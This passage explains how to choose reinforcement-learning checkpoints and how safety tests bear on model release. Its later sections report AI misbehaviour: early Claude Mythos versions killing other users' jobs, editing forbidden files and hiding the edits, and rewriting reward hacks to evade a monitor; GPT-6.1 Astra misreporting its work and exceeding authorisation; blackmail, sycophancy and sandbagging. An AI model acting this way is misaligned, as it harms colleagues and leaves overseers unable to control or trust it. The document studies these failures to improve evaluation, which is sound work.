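In *Credit Where It Matters*, a good score on the tasks used to select checkpoints did not always carry over to Terminal-Bench, the final test. The selection tasks came from the same pool as the training tasks. With one of the two sets of training data, the smaller model solved 15.3 percent of Terminal-Bench 2.0 before reinforcement learning. After training with GRPO, the checkpoint with the best selection score solved only 11.1 percent. Three of the other five methods also ended below the starting model, with scores from 10.8 to 13.1 percent.

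High reward may not have carried over because the ranking, based on only 54 selection tasks, was noisy, or because training episodes stopped after 10 steps while the benchmark allowed 56. With the other training data, which allowed 56 steps, GRPO scored 14.9 percent and the starting model 14.0, but the tasks also differed, so the step limit may not be the cause. Either way, the starting model should be among the candidates, and it's worth comparing it with the chosen checkpoint on tasks from another source before relying on that checkpoint.

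### When the final benchmark picks the checkpoint

If you choose a checkpoint by its benchmark score instead of using a selection set, the winning score will be too high, for the reasons given under the winner's curse. Benchmarks also add a source of bias that fresh episodes can't remove.

Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good on average over all the tasks users might bring, but each does better on some tasks than others. If these differences have a standard deviation of 10 points per task, the checkpoints' true averages on a benchmark of 20 tasks will vary with a standard deviation of 10/√20 = 2.2 points. If the differences are unrelated across tasks and checkpoints, the best checkpoint will be about 1.87 × 2.2 = 4 points better on the benchmark than on tasks in general. This advantage would persist if the checkpoint were rerun on the same benchmark, because it really is better at those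 20 tasks, and would disappear only on new tasks.

If a final report is meant to cover new tasks, its fresh episodes should therefore come from fresh tasks. A new version of the same benchmark may not provide them. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 both have 89 tasks and share at least some of them, so choosing a checkpoint on one and reporting results on the other would not be an independent test.

Choosing a checkpoint by its benchmark score also distorts comparisons between methods. If one team saves 100 checkpoints and reports the best score, while another reports the score of its last checkpoint, the first team has had 100 chances to find a checkpoint that suits the benchmark. No one can correct for this advantage without knowing how many checkpoints each team tried and how much those checkpoints differed.

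### More tasks or more episodes per task

With a fixed number of episodes, it is usually better to spread them over many tasks. Let s_b be the standard deviation between tasks, meaning how much a policy's expected reward varies from one task to another, and s_w the standard deviation between episodes of the same task. If T tasks are a random sample of the tasks of interest and share N episodes equally, the standard error of the mean follows the earlier formula for several training runs, with tasks in place of runs:

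SE = √(s_b²/T + s_w²/N)

More episodes shrink only the second term. With s_b = 20, s_w = 30 and 1,000 episodes, the result depends heavily on the number of tasks:

| Tasks | Episodes per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 20 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.1 |

With 20 tasks, even 10,000 episodes would leave a standard error of 4.5. The tasks also have to be substantially different, because 20 variants of one programming exercise are closer to one task than to 20.

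Published error ranges often leave out the variation that comes from which tasks were sampled. For example, *Credit Where It Matters* reports a score of 25.2 ± 1.0 percent for its new method, based on 15 attempts at each of 89 tasks. For a new sample of similar tasks, the standard error could be as large as √(0.25 × 0.75/89), or 4.6 percentage points, if the agent always solves a quarter of the tasks and never solves the rest.

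The comparison with GRPO is more reliable than that suggests, because both methods were tested on the same tasks. The new method had a higher success rate on 31 tasks, a lower rate on 5, and the same rate on 53. A lucky choice of tasks is unlikely to produce such a split.

Testing checkpoints on the same tasks helps when comparing them, just as using the same starting states does. The standard error of the comparison then depends on how much the difference between their scores varies from task to task. If that difference has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks, then with 1,000 episodes per checkpoint, its standard error is 2.6 points over 20 shared tasks and 1.5 over 200. Adding tasks still helps, but less than it does when estimating a single checkpoint's score.

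In a game with generated levels, each evaluation episode can use a new task. A programming task with reliable tests may take hours to write, while another attempt at an existing task takes minutes. Once all the existing tasks are in use, extra attempts are still useful until s_w²/N is small compared with s_b²/T, and after that the time is better spent writing new tasks.

### Blind spots in the selection tasks

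The tasks used to select a checkpoint can be new to the policy but still too similar to the training tasks. The deeper network trained on unlimited CoinRun levels solved 98.1 percent of training levels and 98.3 percent of unseen ones, so it had no generalisation gap. But the coin was at the right-hand end of every level. A policy that ignored coins and ran to the end could have earned the same scores, and testing it on 10,000 more levels from the same generator would not have revealed the problem.

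Filtering tasks can also leave a gap in the selection set that is harder to notice. For the smaller model and one set of training data, *Credit Where It Matters* gave the starting model four attempts at each of 1,376 candidate tasks. It discarded the 639 tasks that the model never solved and the 200 that it always solved, for the same reason that DAPO drops such tasks, and divided the remaining 537 into training and selection tasks. This filtering makes sense for training, but the selection score would not fall if a checkpoint forgot how to solve the 200 easy tasks. The selection set should therefore include a few tasks that the starting model always solves.

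The scoring can have the same weakness as the tasks. In *PRAGREST*, the judge that scored the selection questions also supplied the training reward. Park and colleagues checked 100 of its decisions and found that 80 matched people's, and that people rejected 22 percent of the answers it had accepted. If training teaches the model a kind of wrong answer that this judge tends to accept, the selection score will rise along with the training reward. Scoring the selection questions with a different judge, or having people check a sample from the leading checkpoints, would make the test more independent.

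A good way to look for blind spots is to list what never changes in the training tasks and build a few selection tasks that each change one of those things. For a coding agent, perhaps every training task had its bug in the most recently edited file, or every project used the same test framework. The results should be kept separate from the main average, since ten unusual tasks among 200 ordinary ones would hardly change it. A sharp drop in a checkpoint's score when the bug is in an older file matters more than a small lead on other tasks.

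If every checkpoint fails such a test, choosing among them can't help, and the training tasks need to change. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 percent. The maze agent needed much more variation, so there is no general rule for how much is enough. Once training includes misplaced coins, good results on them show less about what the agent will do when something else changes, so the next round of selection needs a test that changes something new.

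## Criteria other than mean episode reward

Mean episode reward on well-chosen tasks is a sensible default for ranking checkpoints, but it isn't always the best criterion. It can hide rare disasters, it barely changes when an agent trains against copies of itself, and measuring it requires running episodes that may be expensive or dangerous. Other criteria avoid these problems but introduce their own errors.

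### The worst of a few episodes

In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) measured sudden drops in performance under TD3, a common algorithm for simulated robots. They evaluated the policy every 5,000 steps. Late in a long run, there was about a 30 percent chance that at least one of the next ten evaluations would be 50 percent worse than the current one. Their algorithm, TD7, therefore keeps a checkpoint alongside the policy it is training and compares the two by their worst episodes.

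Algorithms of this kind reuse old data and usually update the policy after every step, so no single policy plays a whole episode. TD7 instead freezes the policy for several episodes and makes up the postponed updates afterwards. Because the episodes also supply training data, the selection needs no extra play. In the later part of training, TD7 repeats these steps:

1. Play an episode with the frozen policy and store the data.
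2. If the episode reward is no higher than the checkpoint's score, stop the assessment.
3. Otherwise play another episode, up to 20 in total. If all 20 beat the checkpoint's score, save the policy as the new checkpoint, with its lowest episode reward as the score to beat.
4. Whether or not the policy passed, make one update for every step played and start again with the updated policy.

The policy with the higher mean episode reward can have the lower minimum. Suppose one policy earns 120 in 90 percent of its episodes and 20 in the rest, for a mean of 110, while another always earns between 95 and 105, with a mean of 100. Over 20 episodes, the first has an 88 percent chance of at least one bad episode, which would make its minimum 20, against roughly 95 for the second. Over 5 episodes that chance is only 41 percent, so the first would usually have the higher minimum too.

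Stopping early lets TD7 reject bad candidates after few episodes. If the score to beat is 95, TD7 needs an average of 2 episodes to assess a policy that falls below 95 half the time. The erratic policy in the example takes about 9.

Minimums are comparable only if they come from the same number of episodes. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30, the lowest of 5 averages 35 points below the mean and the lowest of 20 averages 56 below. TD7 changes the number of episodes partway through training, using one per assessment for the first 750,000 steps and up to 20 afterwards. At the switch, it multiplies the checkpoint's score by 0.9 so that one lucky episode can't prevent later policies from replacing the checkpoint. If the score is negative, this makes the checkpoint harder to beat, because a score of −100 becomes −90.

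TD7 starts by assessing policies on single episodes because long assessments slow early learning. When Fujimoto and colleagues allowed 20 episodes from the start, the reward on HalfCheetah after 300,000 steps was 12,289 instead of 15,031, and with 50 episodes it was 6,658. After 5 million steps the differences were small.

They also compared selection by the minimum with selection by the mean. The table shows mean reward after 5 million steps, averaged over ten training runs.

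| Selection | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of up to 20 episodes | 18,165 | 4,075 | 7,397 | 10,133 | 10,281 |
| Mean of 20 episodes | 18,137 | 4,061 | 7,347 | 9,866 | 9,850 |
| No checkpoints | 18,328 | 3,851 | 6,519 | 10,388 | 9,521 |

Only the 13 percent gain over using no checkpoints on Walker2d is clearly larger than the uncertainty. Using the minimum gives slightly better results than using the mean in every column, but all five differences could be due to chance. The comparison barely tests the main reason for using the minimum, because the table reports mean rewards. A policy that avoided rare falls by moving more cautiously might not score any higher on that measure.

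The minimum episode reward works badly with pass/fail rewards. A policy that succeeds 90 percent of the time will probably fail at least once in 20 episodes and score zero, the same as a policy that always fails. One impossible starting state also gives every policy the same minimum. If there is time for 200 episodes per checkpoint, the mean of the worst 20 is a steadier measure of bad outcomes than the single worst.

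### Win rate against the current best

In self-play, an agent learns a game by playing against copies of itself. If a win earns 1 and a loss −1, the two players' rewards add up to zero. The mean reward stays near zero however strong the agent becomes, because its opponent improves at the same rate.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, chose checkpoints by win rate. Every 1,000 updates, training produced a new checkpoint, which played 400 games against the best checkpoint so far. If it won more than 55 percent, it became the new best and generated the games for further training. Training continued from the newest network even when its checkpoint was rejected.

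The 5-point margin makes it less likely that a candidate passes by luck. If two players are equally strong, the standard error of the win rate over 400 games is √(0.5 × 0.5/400) = 2.5 points, so 55 percent is two standard errors above 50 percent. The table shows how often a candidate would pass.

| True win rate against the best player | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 48% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 52% | 11% |
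| 58% | 88% |

The gate almost never accepts a weaker player, but it also rejects most small improvements. These can still accumulate, because the opponent stays the same until a candidate passes. Suppose three successive checkpoints each beat the one before in 52 percent of games. If playing strength adds up as it does in chess's Elo ratings, the third would beat the original opponent in about 56 percent of games and would pass more often than not.

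The gate uses 400 games per checkpoint, compared with the 25,000 that the best player generates in one round of self-play. AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds to choose a move, so if a game lasts 200 moves, one test takes about nine hours of machine time, although many games can run at once. The test also needs varied openings or some randomness in play, because two players that always choose the same move in the same position would repeat one game 400 times.

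*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version of the AlphaGo Zero algorithm that also plays chess and shogi. AlphaZero has no gate. It continually updates a single network and always generates games with the latest weights, which avoids generating data with an old player when a slightly better one hasn't yet passed the gate. This is reasonable when learning is stable, but AlphaZero's success doesn't measure the effect of dropping the gate, because it differs from AlphaGo Zero in other ways too. Its success also doesn't show which checkpoint to keep at the end of a run that fluctuates.

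A checkpoint that beats the current best may not be stronger against other opponents. According to the news report *Self taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*, agents trained purely by reinforcement learning have often beaten their predecessor but forgotten how to beat earlier versions of themselves. Three checkpoints can even form a cycle in which B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. A gate that tests each new checkpoint only against the current best could accept each of them in turn without any overall progress.

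Testing against a pool of opponents reveals this. An invented example, in percent of games won:

| Opponent | Candidate X | Candidate Y |
|---|---|---|
| Current best | 58 | 54 |
| Earlier checkpoint | 42 | 70 |
| Program with a different style | 47 | 66 |

A 55 percent gate would accept X and reject Y, although Y is much stronger against the other two opponents. The pool should include at least one player from outside the training run, since checkpoints from the same run may all share a weakness. The average win rate over the pool is a fair summary if future opponents will be similarly varied. If opponents can choose the style that works best against the agent, the lowest win rate is a better guide.

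### Reward on the answers the model was least sure of

Most language-model training programs compute the reward for every answer and the probability that the model gave each token. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, use these records to rank checkpoints without extra episodes. They expect rewards on the hardest questions to be more informative than the overall mean, and treat a question as hard if the model was unsure of its answers. The uncertainty of an answer with T tokens is

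U = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

where p₁ is the probability the model gave the first token, and so on. A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.11, while one with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 has an uncertainty of 0.40. Dividing by T prevents long answers from counting as uncertain merely because they are long.

To score a checkpoint, the program collects the questions from the δ updates before it and averages the uncertainty of the answers to each question. The checkpoint's score is the mean reward on the p percent of questions with the highest average uncertainty.

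Nguyen and colleagues tested this on three models of up to 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on three sets of maths problems, with three random seeds per combination. Each run had 1,000 updates, with 8 questions per update and 8 answers per question. They saved a checkpoint every 100 updates and used δ = 100, so each score used 800 questions. With p = 3, their setting for the smallest model on one training set, only 24 questions remained. If success depends mostly on the question, the standard error of a score from 24 questions could be as large as 10 points.

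They then measured the chosen checkpoints' accuracy on four maths benchmarks, giving 36 combinations of model, training set and benchmark. Their method had a higher mean accuracy than ordinary validation in 28 combinations, a lower one in 6 and the same in 2. It did better than the last checkpoint in 24 and worse in 10. This is better than expected by chance, but the 36 results are not independent, because all four benchmarks test the same checkpoints.

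The gains are also small. The new method led ordinary validation by an average of 1.4 points, and more than half of that lead came from AMC 2023, a benchmark with only 50 problems by the paper's count. On the other three benchmarks, the lead averaged 0.75 points. The spread between seeds was sometimes much larger than the difference between methods. For one model on AMC 2023, ordinary validation scored 52.5 percent with a standard deviation of 13.9, while the new method scored 50.8 percent with a standard deviation of 1.2.

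The way the researchers set p is also a problem. For each combination of model and training set, they chose the value that gave the highest accuracy on MATH-500, one of the four benchmarks. The method still beat validation in 21 of 27 combinations when that benchmark was left out, so tuning doesn't explain the whole lead. But someone who has a benchmark for tuning p could use it to choose the checkpoint directly.

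Another result raises doubts about why the method works. For the smallest model, the researchers reduced δ from 100 to 10, and accuracy stayed about the same on most benchmarks. With δ = 10 and p = 3, the score depends on two or three questions, which is far too few to rank ten checkpoints reliably. Perhaps the checkpoints in that experiment were so similar that the choice hardly mattered.

The score also has some weaknesses of ordinary training reward. It comes from policies slightly older than the checkpoint, and each checkpoint is scored on different questions. In the runs on GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school maths problems, 1,000 updates covered the data only about once, so two checkpoints had almost no questions in common. Reward hacking can also raise the score, and the hardest questions may be the most exposed to it, since some models cheat when they can't find a real solution.

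### Scoring without running the policy

Testing every checkpoint is sometimes impractical or unsafe. A robot needs supervision and can break things, and a policy that controls a factory or recommends treatments could do harm during the test. One option is off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's expected reward from data collected under an earlier policy.

If the records include the earlier policy's action probabilities, importance sampling can reweight the recorded episodes, as it does for stale training data. Here too the ratios multiply over an episode, so the estimate may depend on a few episodes with very large weights. Reweighting also can't show the results of actions that the earlier policy never took.

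The other main approach trains a network on the records to predict the reward each checkpoint would earn. It needs no action probabilities, but its predictions can be badly wrong for actions missing from the data. Fujimoto and colleagues describe such a prediction as "effectively a guess". In some of their experiments with Ant, large drops in actual reward coincided with jumps in predicted reward. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest prediction could therefore select the one whose actions differ most from those in the data. Limiting predictions to the range found in the data stabilised training, but a prediction within that range can still be wrong.

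Robotics teams often have recordings of successful attempts but no reward for each step. A common method is to run each checkpoint on the recorded camera images, compare its chosen actions with the recorded ones and keep the checkpoint with the lowest average error. *RACE* gives two reasons this can rank policies badly. Robots can correct many small errors, so reducing those errors may not make the robot succeed more often. The comparison also continues along the recorded path after an error that would have ended the attempt, so the later steps cover situations the robot would never have reached.

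Suppose a recording has 100 steps. Policy A is off by 0.01 at every step except the 30th, where it is off by 5 and drops a cup. Policy B is off by 0.1 at every step but completes the task. The average errors are 0.06 for A and 0.1 for B, so choosing the policy with the lower average error means choosing the one that drops the cup.

*RACE* replaces the average with a score that ignores small errors and lets a large one reduce everything after it. For each recorded moment, the program finds the most similar moments in the whole set of recordings and measures how much the actions at those moments differ from one another. A chosen percentile of those differences becomes the threshold η. It is low where successful attempts all do the same thing, such as placing a lid, and higher where they vary. An error δ then gets the score

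w = exp(−max(0, δ/η − 1))

An error up to the threshold scores 1, and one twice as large scores 0.37. The method scores different kinds of movement separately, such as position and rotation, and combines them into a step score p with an average that favours the lower values. For example, scores of 1 and 0 combine to 0.38. The checkpoint's score on a recording with T steps is

S = (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T) / T, where C_t = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t

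With a threshold of 0.2, B scores 1 at every step, so its total is 1. A scores 1 for 29 steps and almost 0 from the 30th onwards, so its total is 0.29.

An experiment with a simulated robot putting a lid on a box shows why the timing of errors matters. In one test, the researchers disturbed a policy slightly at every step. In another, they disturbed the same policy more strongly, but only at delicate moments such as aligning the lid. Average squared error changed by about 2.5 percent in both tests, but the success rate fell by 4 percentage points in the first and 40 in the second. The new score fell by 1.4 percent and 53 percent, respectively.

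The main comparison covered eight simulated tasks, with ten training runs per task and 12 checkpoints per run. The researchers ran every checkpoint 200 times to find its real success rate. The table shows the rank correlation between each criterion's ranking of the checkpoints and their ranking by real success rate, using 10 successful recordings from each source. Validation loss is the training objective measured on those recordings.

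| Source of the recordings | *RACE* | Validation loss | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations kept out of training | 0.83 | 0.52 | −0.22 |
| Successful runs of another policy | 0.79 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| The same policy with added noise | 0.78 | −0.47 | 0.30 |

Validation loss did better on most tasks than its averages suggest. With the demonstrations, it ranked checkpoints almost backwards on one task (−0.89) and poorly on another (−0.40), but on the other six it averaged 0.91, slightly better than the new method's 0.87. The new method's main advantage with good demonstrations is that it didn't fail badly on any task, which matters because nobody knows in advance where validation loss will fail. The second row should be read with some caution because two of the eight tasks have almost identical results in every column, possibly through a copying error.

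In 1,800 trials on real robots, the method's rankings again agreed with success rates better than the alternatives' rankings did. But each checkpoint had only 30 trials per task, so its measured success rate had a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, and the true order of the checkpoints was uncertain.

The method's average correlation was 0.80 with settings tuned for each task, but fell to 0.69 with one shared set. Tuning the settings by how well they rank checkpoints requires real success rates, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary. All the policies learned by imitating demonstrations, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning may find a better way to do the task and get a low score for departing from the recordings.

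The score ranks checkpoints but doesn't estimate their success rates, so the chosen checkpoint still needs trials on the real robot. The score is most useful for deciding which checkpoints to test. With the demonstrations, the method ranked the best of 12 checkpoints first in only 44 percent of runs, but in the top five in 95 percent. At 30 trials per checkpoint, testing five takes 150 trials, compared with 360 for all 12.

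### Matching the criterion to the situation

| Situation | Criterion for ranking | What to check before the final choice |
|---|---|---|
| One bad episode is costly and rewards vary in size | Worst episode, or mean of the worst tenth | Mean reward, since the most cautious policy may achieve little |
| The agent trains by self-play | Win rate against a pool of opponents | Results against players from outside the run |
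| A language-model run has logs but little money for evaluation | Reward on the least certain answers | The last checkpoint, on questions kept out of training |
| Robot trials are expensive and successful recordings exist | *RACE* | Real trials of the top few |
| An earlier policy's actions and rewards are on record | Off-policy estimate | How many episodes carry most of the weight |

In the last three situations, the criterion replaces a measurement that is impractical to make for every checkpoint. It should therefore be used only to pick a shortlist, since running even a few dozen real episodes for each finalist can expose a serious mistake. In the first two, the criterion measures something closer to what the user wants than mean reward does, so the user can also base the final choice on it.

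### Limits first, then reward

Users often care about several things at once. A walking robot should move fast but rarely fall. One solution is a weighted sum, which subtracts a fixed number of points from the reward for each fall. Another is to set a limit on falls, discard every checkpoint that exceeds it, and choose the highest mean reward among the rest. Suppose three checkpoints each play 200 episodes:

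| Checkpoint | Mean reward | Episodes with a fall | Reward minus 50 points per fall, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 88 | 1 | 87.75 |
| 400 | 93 | 3 | 92.25 |
| 500 | 97 | 14 | 93.5 |

The weighted sum selects checkpoint 500, which falls in 7 percent of episodes. A 5 percent limit on falls rules out checkpoint 500 and selects checkpoint 400 instead. A weighted sum is right if extra speed can make up for extra falls and someone can say how many falls a point of reward is worth. A limit is better if a certain fall rate is unacceptable at any speed. It is also easier to explain to people who don't know the reward's scale.

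The measured rate should be comfortably below the limit, because a checkpoint can look safe by luck in a small sample. To be 95 percent confident that a checkpoint falls in fewer than 5 percent of episodes, you can accept at most 4 falls in 200 episodes, even though 10 falls would be exactly 5 percent. Fifty episodes are too few, even with no falls. If the limit is 1 percent, you need about 300 episodes without a fall.

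Testing many checkpoints weakens this protection. A checkpoint with a true fall rate of 6 percent of episodes has about a 0.6 percent chance of passing with 4 or fewer falls in 200. Among 20 such checkpoints, the chance that at least one passes is about 12 percent. The chosen checkpoint should therefore meet the limit again in fresh episodes.

Limits can cover anything measurable, such as the share of hacked episodes, the success rate on easy tasks that the starting model already solved, or the time per episode. They are best set before anyone looks at the scores, because afterwards it is tempting to relax a limit that excludes the favourite. A few limits on serious failures work better than a long list, because each extra limit can exclude good checkpoints by chance. If no checkpoint passes, the options are to measure borderline cases more precisely, train again or openly change the requirement.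 Keeping the checkpoint that misses by the least would treat the limit as a preference.

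## Using safety tests to decide which checkpoint to release

Companies that release large language models also put limits on failures. Before release, they test whether a checkpoint deceives its users, helps with dangerous requests or goes beyond its instructions, and they may hold back one that fails even if its reward is high. But many of these tests run throughout development, and developers change the training when the results are bad, which makes a pass harder to interpret.

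### What Anthropic does with earlier checkpoints

A system card is a developer's published report on a new model and its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes testing many checkpoints, which Anthropic calls snapshots, for dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. Some snapshots had gone through safety training, others were "helpful-only" versions without it, and the last were the release candidates. Anthropic generally ran every test on each snapshot.

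Different snapshots did best in different areas, so Anthropic gave all the snapshots' scores to the people deciding which safeguards the models needed. The highest scores are too high on average because of the winner's curse, but overestimating a dangerous ability leads to stronger safeguards. Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Its account of the release decision explains how the scores affected the safeguards, but not why Anthropic chose one snapshot over another as the release candidate.

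When Anthropic tested how the models handled harmful requests, its experts passed their findings to the training team, which used them to improve later versions.

Earlier snapshots can also help reveal sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose. As thezvi recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts of that model's dangerous-ability tests from the final snapshot, a helpful-only one and two partly trained ones. Another model graded the transcripts, and researchers read the suspicious ones and found no explicit sandbagging. They also checked cases where a later snapshot scored much lower than an earlier one. Such a drop may only mean that the model lost an ability, but nobody would notice it by testing the final snapshot alone.

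A safety test result for one checkpoint may not hold for another. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released model. The test therefore erred on the side of caution, but it would have understated the risk if the released model had been stronger.

### A review that missed the worst behaviour

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview shows how a checkpoint can pass a serious review and still misbehave. Anthropic held back an early version for 24 hours of tests before giving it to staff for wide use as a coding agent. It ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel, including one that replayed a week of real internal coding requests. The reviewers found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing harmful goals and recommended going ahead.

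Staff then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation job, and it ended every similar job on the server, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful. In another, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change and kept the edits out of the project's change history.

Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed this behaviour. The tests included too few long sessions in which the model used real tools, rare behaviour only shows up across a large number of transcripts, and the short deadline encouraged the team to look for blatant failures.

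Safety tests can easily miss bad behaviour simply because it is rare. Early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. Anthropic's main automated audit of the final model used 2,300 sessions. Even at a rate of one in 100,000, a random sample of 2,300 interactions would have only about a 2 percent chance of including a case. The audit used scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour, so it should find more than a random sample would, but only if its designers thought of the right situations.

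Anthropic changed the training several times with these incidents in mind. It reports that the final version is much better, though not completely free of the problem, and that it saw no clear cover-ups by that version. Automated monitoring of coding sessions had found clear cover-ups by the earlier versions in fewer than one transcript in a million. To show with 95 percent confidence that the final version's rate is below one in a million, Anthropic would need about three million transcripts with no clear cover-ups.

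### Two decisions at OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was off, but OpenAI released the update because automated tests and trials with users favoured it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy at the time, so good scores could not rule the problem out. Users' approval was also a poor check, because people often like being flattered.

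OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced in September that it would not. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the task it was authorized to do without checking back.

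Astra had also improved in some ways. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less likely to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. OpenAI decided these gains did not make up for the failures. Jain also described safety decisions as involving a trade-off, so it is unclear whether the company had a fixed limit that no gain could outweigh.

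According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning. The people training the next candidate will therefore know which tests this one failed. That is sensible engineering, but the next candidate's results on those tests will need more careful interpretation.

### Does a pass still mean anything?

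If a developer tests every snapshot, adjusts the training after each failure and stops only when a snapshot passes, the released model will have passed whether or not it is safe. A critic of Anthropic's 2025 system card raised this objection and argued that at least two kinds of bad model could pass the tests.

An unsafe model might pass safety tests because it has learned to behave well in the tested situations but not in others. It might also recognise tests and behave well only during them, or pass by luck when closely related models often fail similar tests. One critic doubted that Claude Opus 4 was secretly dangerous, but thought that the published evidence would have looked much the same if it had been.

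A contributor to Anthropic's alignment assessment, the part of the card that covers deception and harmful goals, replied that this was a poor description of the process. For most of the assessment, the team searched for new inputs that would make the model misbehave, rather than using a fixed list of tests. It is harder to train towards such a search by accident. The contributor conceded that this only postpones the problem, since a developer could also keep adjusting the training until the search finds nothing.

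The team had also done little to target some failures directly. In one test scenario, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. The team did not understand why, and the only specific remedy would have been to train the model on similar scenarios. The team rejected this as too narrow and relied on general training that it hoped would improve the model's behaviour overall. The contributor agreed that the critic's description fit simpler behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

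Another contributor said that the team gave less weight to tests whose results had influenced training, but had not reserved any test until the end. This contributor also saw the earlier snapshots as evidence, because a deceptive model would probably have made a visible mistake in one of them, even if the final version made none. That is plausible for a model that becomes deceptive early and hides it badly, but earlier snapshots offer less protection if the deception appears late in training.

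The first contributor's main defence was that the alignment assessment was never meant to prove Opus 4 safe. The case for releasing it rested mostly on its limited abilities, because even a badly behaved model can't do catastrophic harm if it isn't capable enough. Others in the discussion were not reassured. If the tests were inadequate for weaker models, they saw no reason to expect adequate ones in time for dangerous models.

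That worry has become more pressing. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that Mythos Preview may be able to carry out every harmful course of action the report considers, given enough computing time, no monitoring and repeated attempts. Anthropic still relies on the model's limited ability to act reliably and in secret, but it can no longer rely on a general lack of ability, so its conclusion depends more on the alignment tests and on monitoring.

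### Rejecting candidates and training towards the test

Suppose 20 percent of candidate checkpoints are sound and always pass the safety tests, while flawed ones pass 10 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 candidates, all 200 sound ones pass, along with 80 of the 800 flawed ones. A candidate that passes is therefore sound with probability 200/280, or about 71 percent.

If the developer discards each failure and trains a new, independent candidate in the same way, that probability stays at 71 percent, whether the second candidate or the twentieth is the first to pass. The winner's curse doesn't apply because each candidate must meet the same fixed standard, however many failed before it.

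Now suppose the developer adjusts the training after each failure, and flawed candidates learn to pass 60 percent of the time without becoming sounder. Out of 1,000 candidates, 200 sound and 480 flawed ones pass. The chance that a passing candidate is sound falls to 200/680, or 29 percent, which is not much better than choosing without a test.

The first result assumes we know that the training method produces sound candidates 20 percent of the time, which we usually don't. Suppose instead that the method is equally likely to be good, producing sound candidates 40 percent of the time, or bad, producing none. The average is still 20 percent, but each failure now makes it more likely that the method is bad.

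| First candidate to pass | Probability that it is sound |
|---|---|
| 1st | 71% |
| 3rd | 54% |
| 5th | 32% |
| 10th | 4% |

In this example, the developer has not trained towards the test. The long run of failures is evidence that the method doesn't work, and the tenth candidate probably passed by luck.

The second result assumes that adjusting the training fixes none of the flawed candidates. If it fixed half of them, 600 of the 1,000 candidates would be sound. Even if the remaining 400 passed 60 percent of the time, 600 of the 840 passing candidates, or 71 percent, would again be sound. If those 400 still passed only 10 percent of the time, the figure would be 94 percent. The effect of adjusting the training after a failed test therefore depends on how many flaws the adjustment fixes and how many it only hides from the test.

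Both calculations assume that sound candidates always pass. If they passed 80 percent of the time, the original 71 percent would fall only to 67 percent.

Real development lies between the two cases. Snapshots from one run are far from independent, because each starts from the weights of the one before and may inherit its flaws. Retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive, so a developer who finds a problem will usually try to fix the existing model. But most developers want to fix the underlying problem, and many fixes do change behaviour beyond the test.

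Anthropic, for example, added training tasks for Mythos Preview that penalised behaviour such as destroying files or gaining unauthorised access. It designed these tasks to differ from its tests and did not use test scores to refine them. It also did not try to copy the internal work in which the worst incidents had happened, so any improvement there had to come from the model applying what it had learned to new situations. Such an improvement is better evidence of a repair than a higher score on a test the model had practised, although the evidence comes from the company that made the changes.

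Another experiment in the same document measures how much repeated attempts help a model evade a check. Anthropic took examples of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught, and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to look less suspicious. After a single attempt, the monitor still rated every type of hack as severe. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40 percent of the hacks rated below severe. Anthropic considers the second setting unrealistically harsh because it does not train against this monitor. Rewriting a transcript also differs from training a model, but the experiment shows that a check can fail after many attempts to evade it even if the first attempt doesn't succeed.

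Similarly, choosing or training models by what a monitor flags in their written reasoning can favour reasoning that only looks harmless.

### Keeping the tests informative

Developers should keep some safety tests out of development for the same reason they keep final test tasks out. In the example where flawed candidates pass 60 percent of the time, suppose the developer also has a test that has never influenced training, and flawed candidates pass it 10 percent of the time. Of the 480 flawed candidates that passed the first test, only 48 would pass this one. A candidate that passed both would have a 200/248, or 81 percent, chance of being sound. If the developer also trained towards the second test until 60 percent of those flawed candidates passed it, that chance would be 41 percent.

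The calculation assumes that passing one test doesn't make a flawed candidate more likely to pass the other. This assumption fails if the model can recognise tests, since it could pass both that way. The reserved tests should therefore resemble real use as closely as possible and differ from the earlier ones in more than wording.

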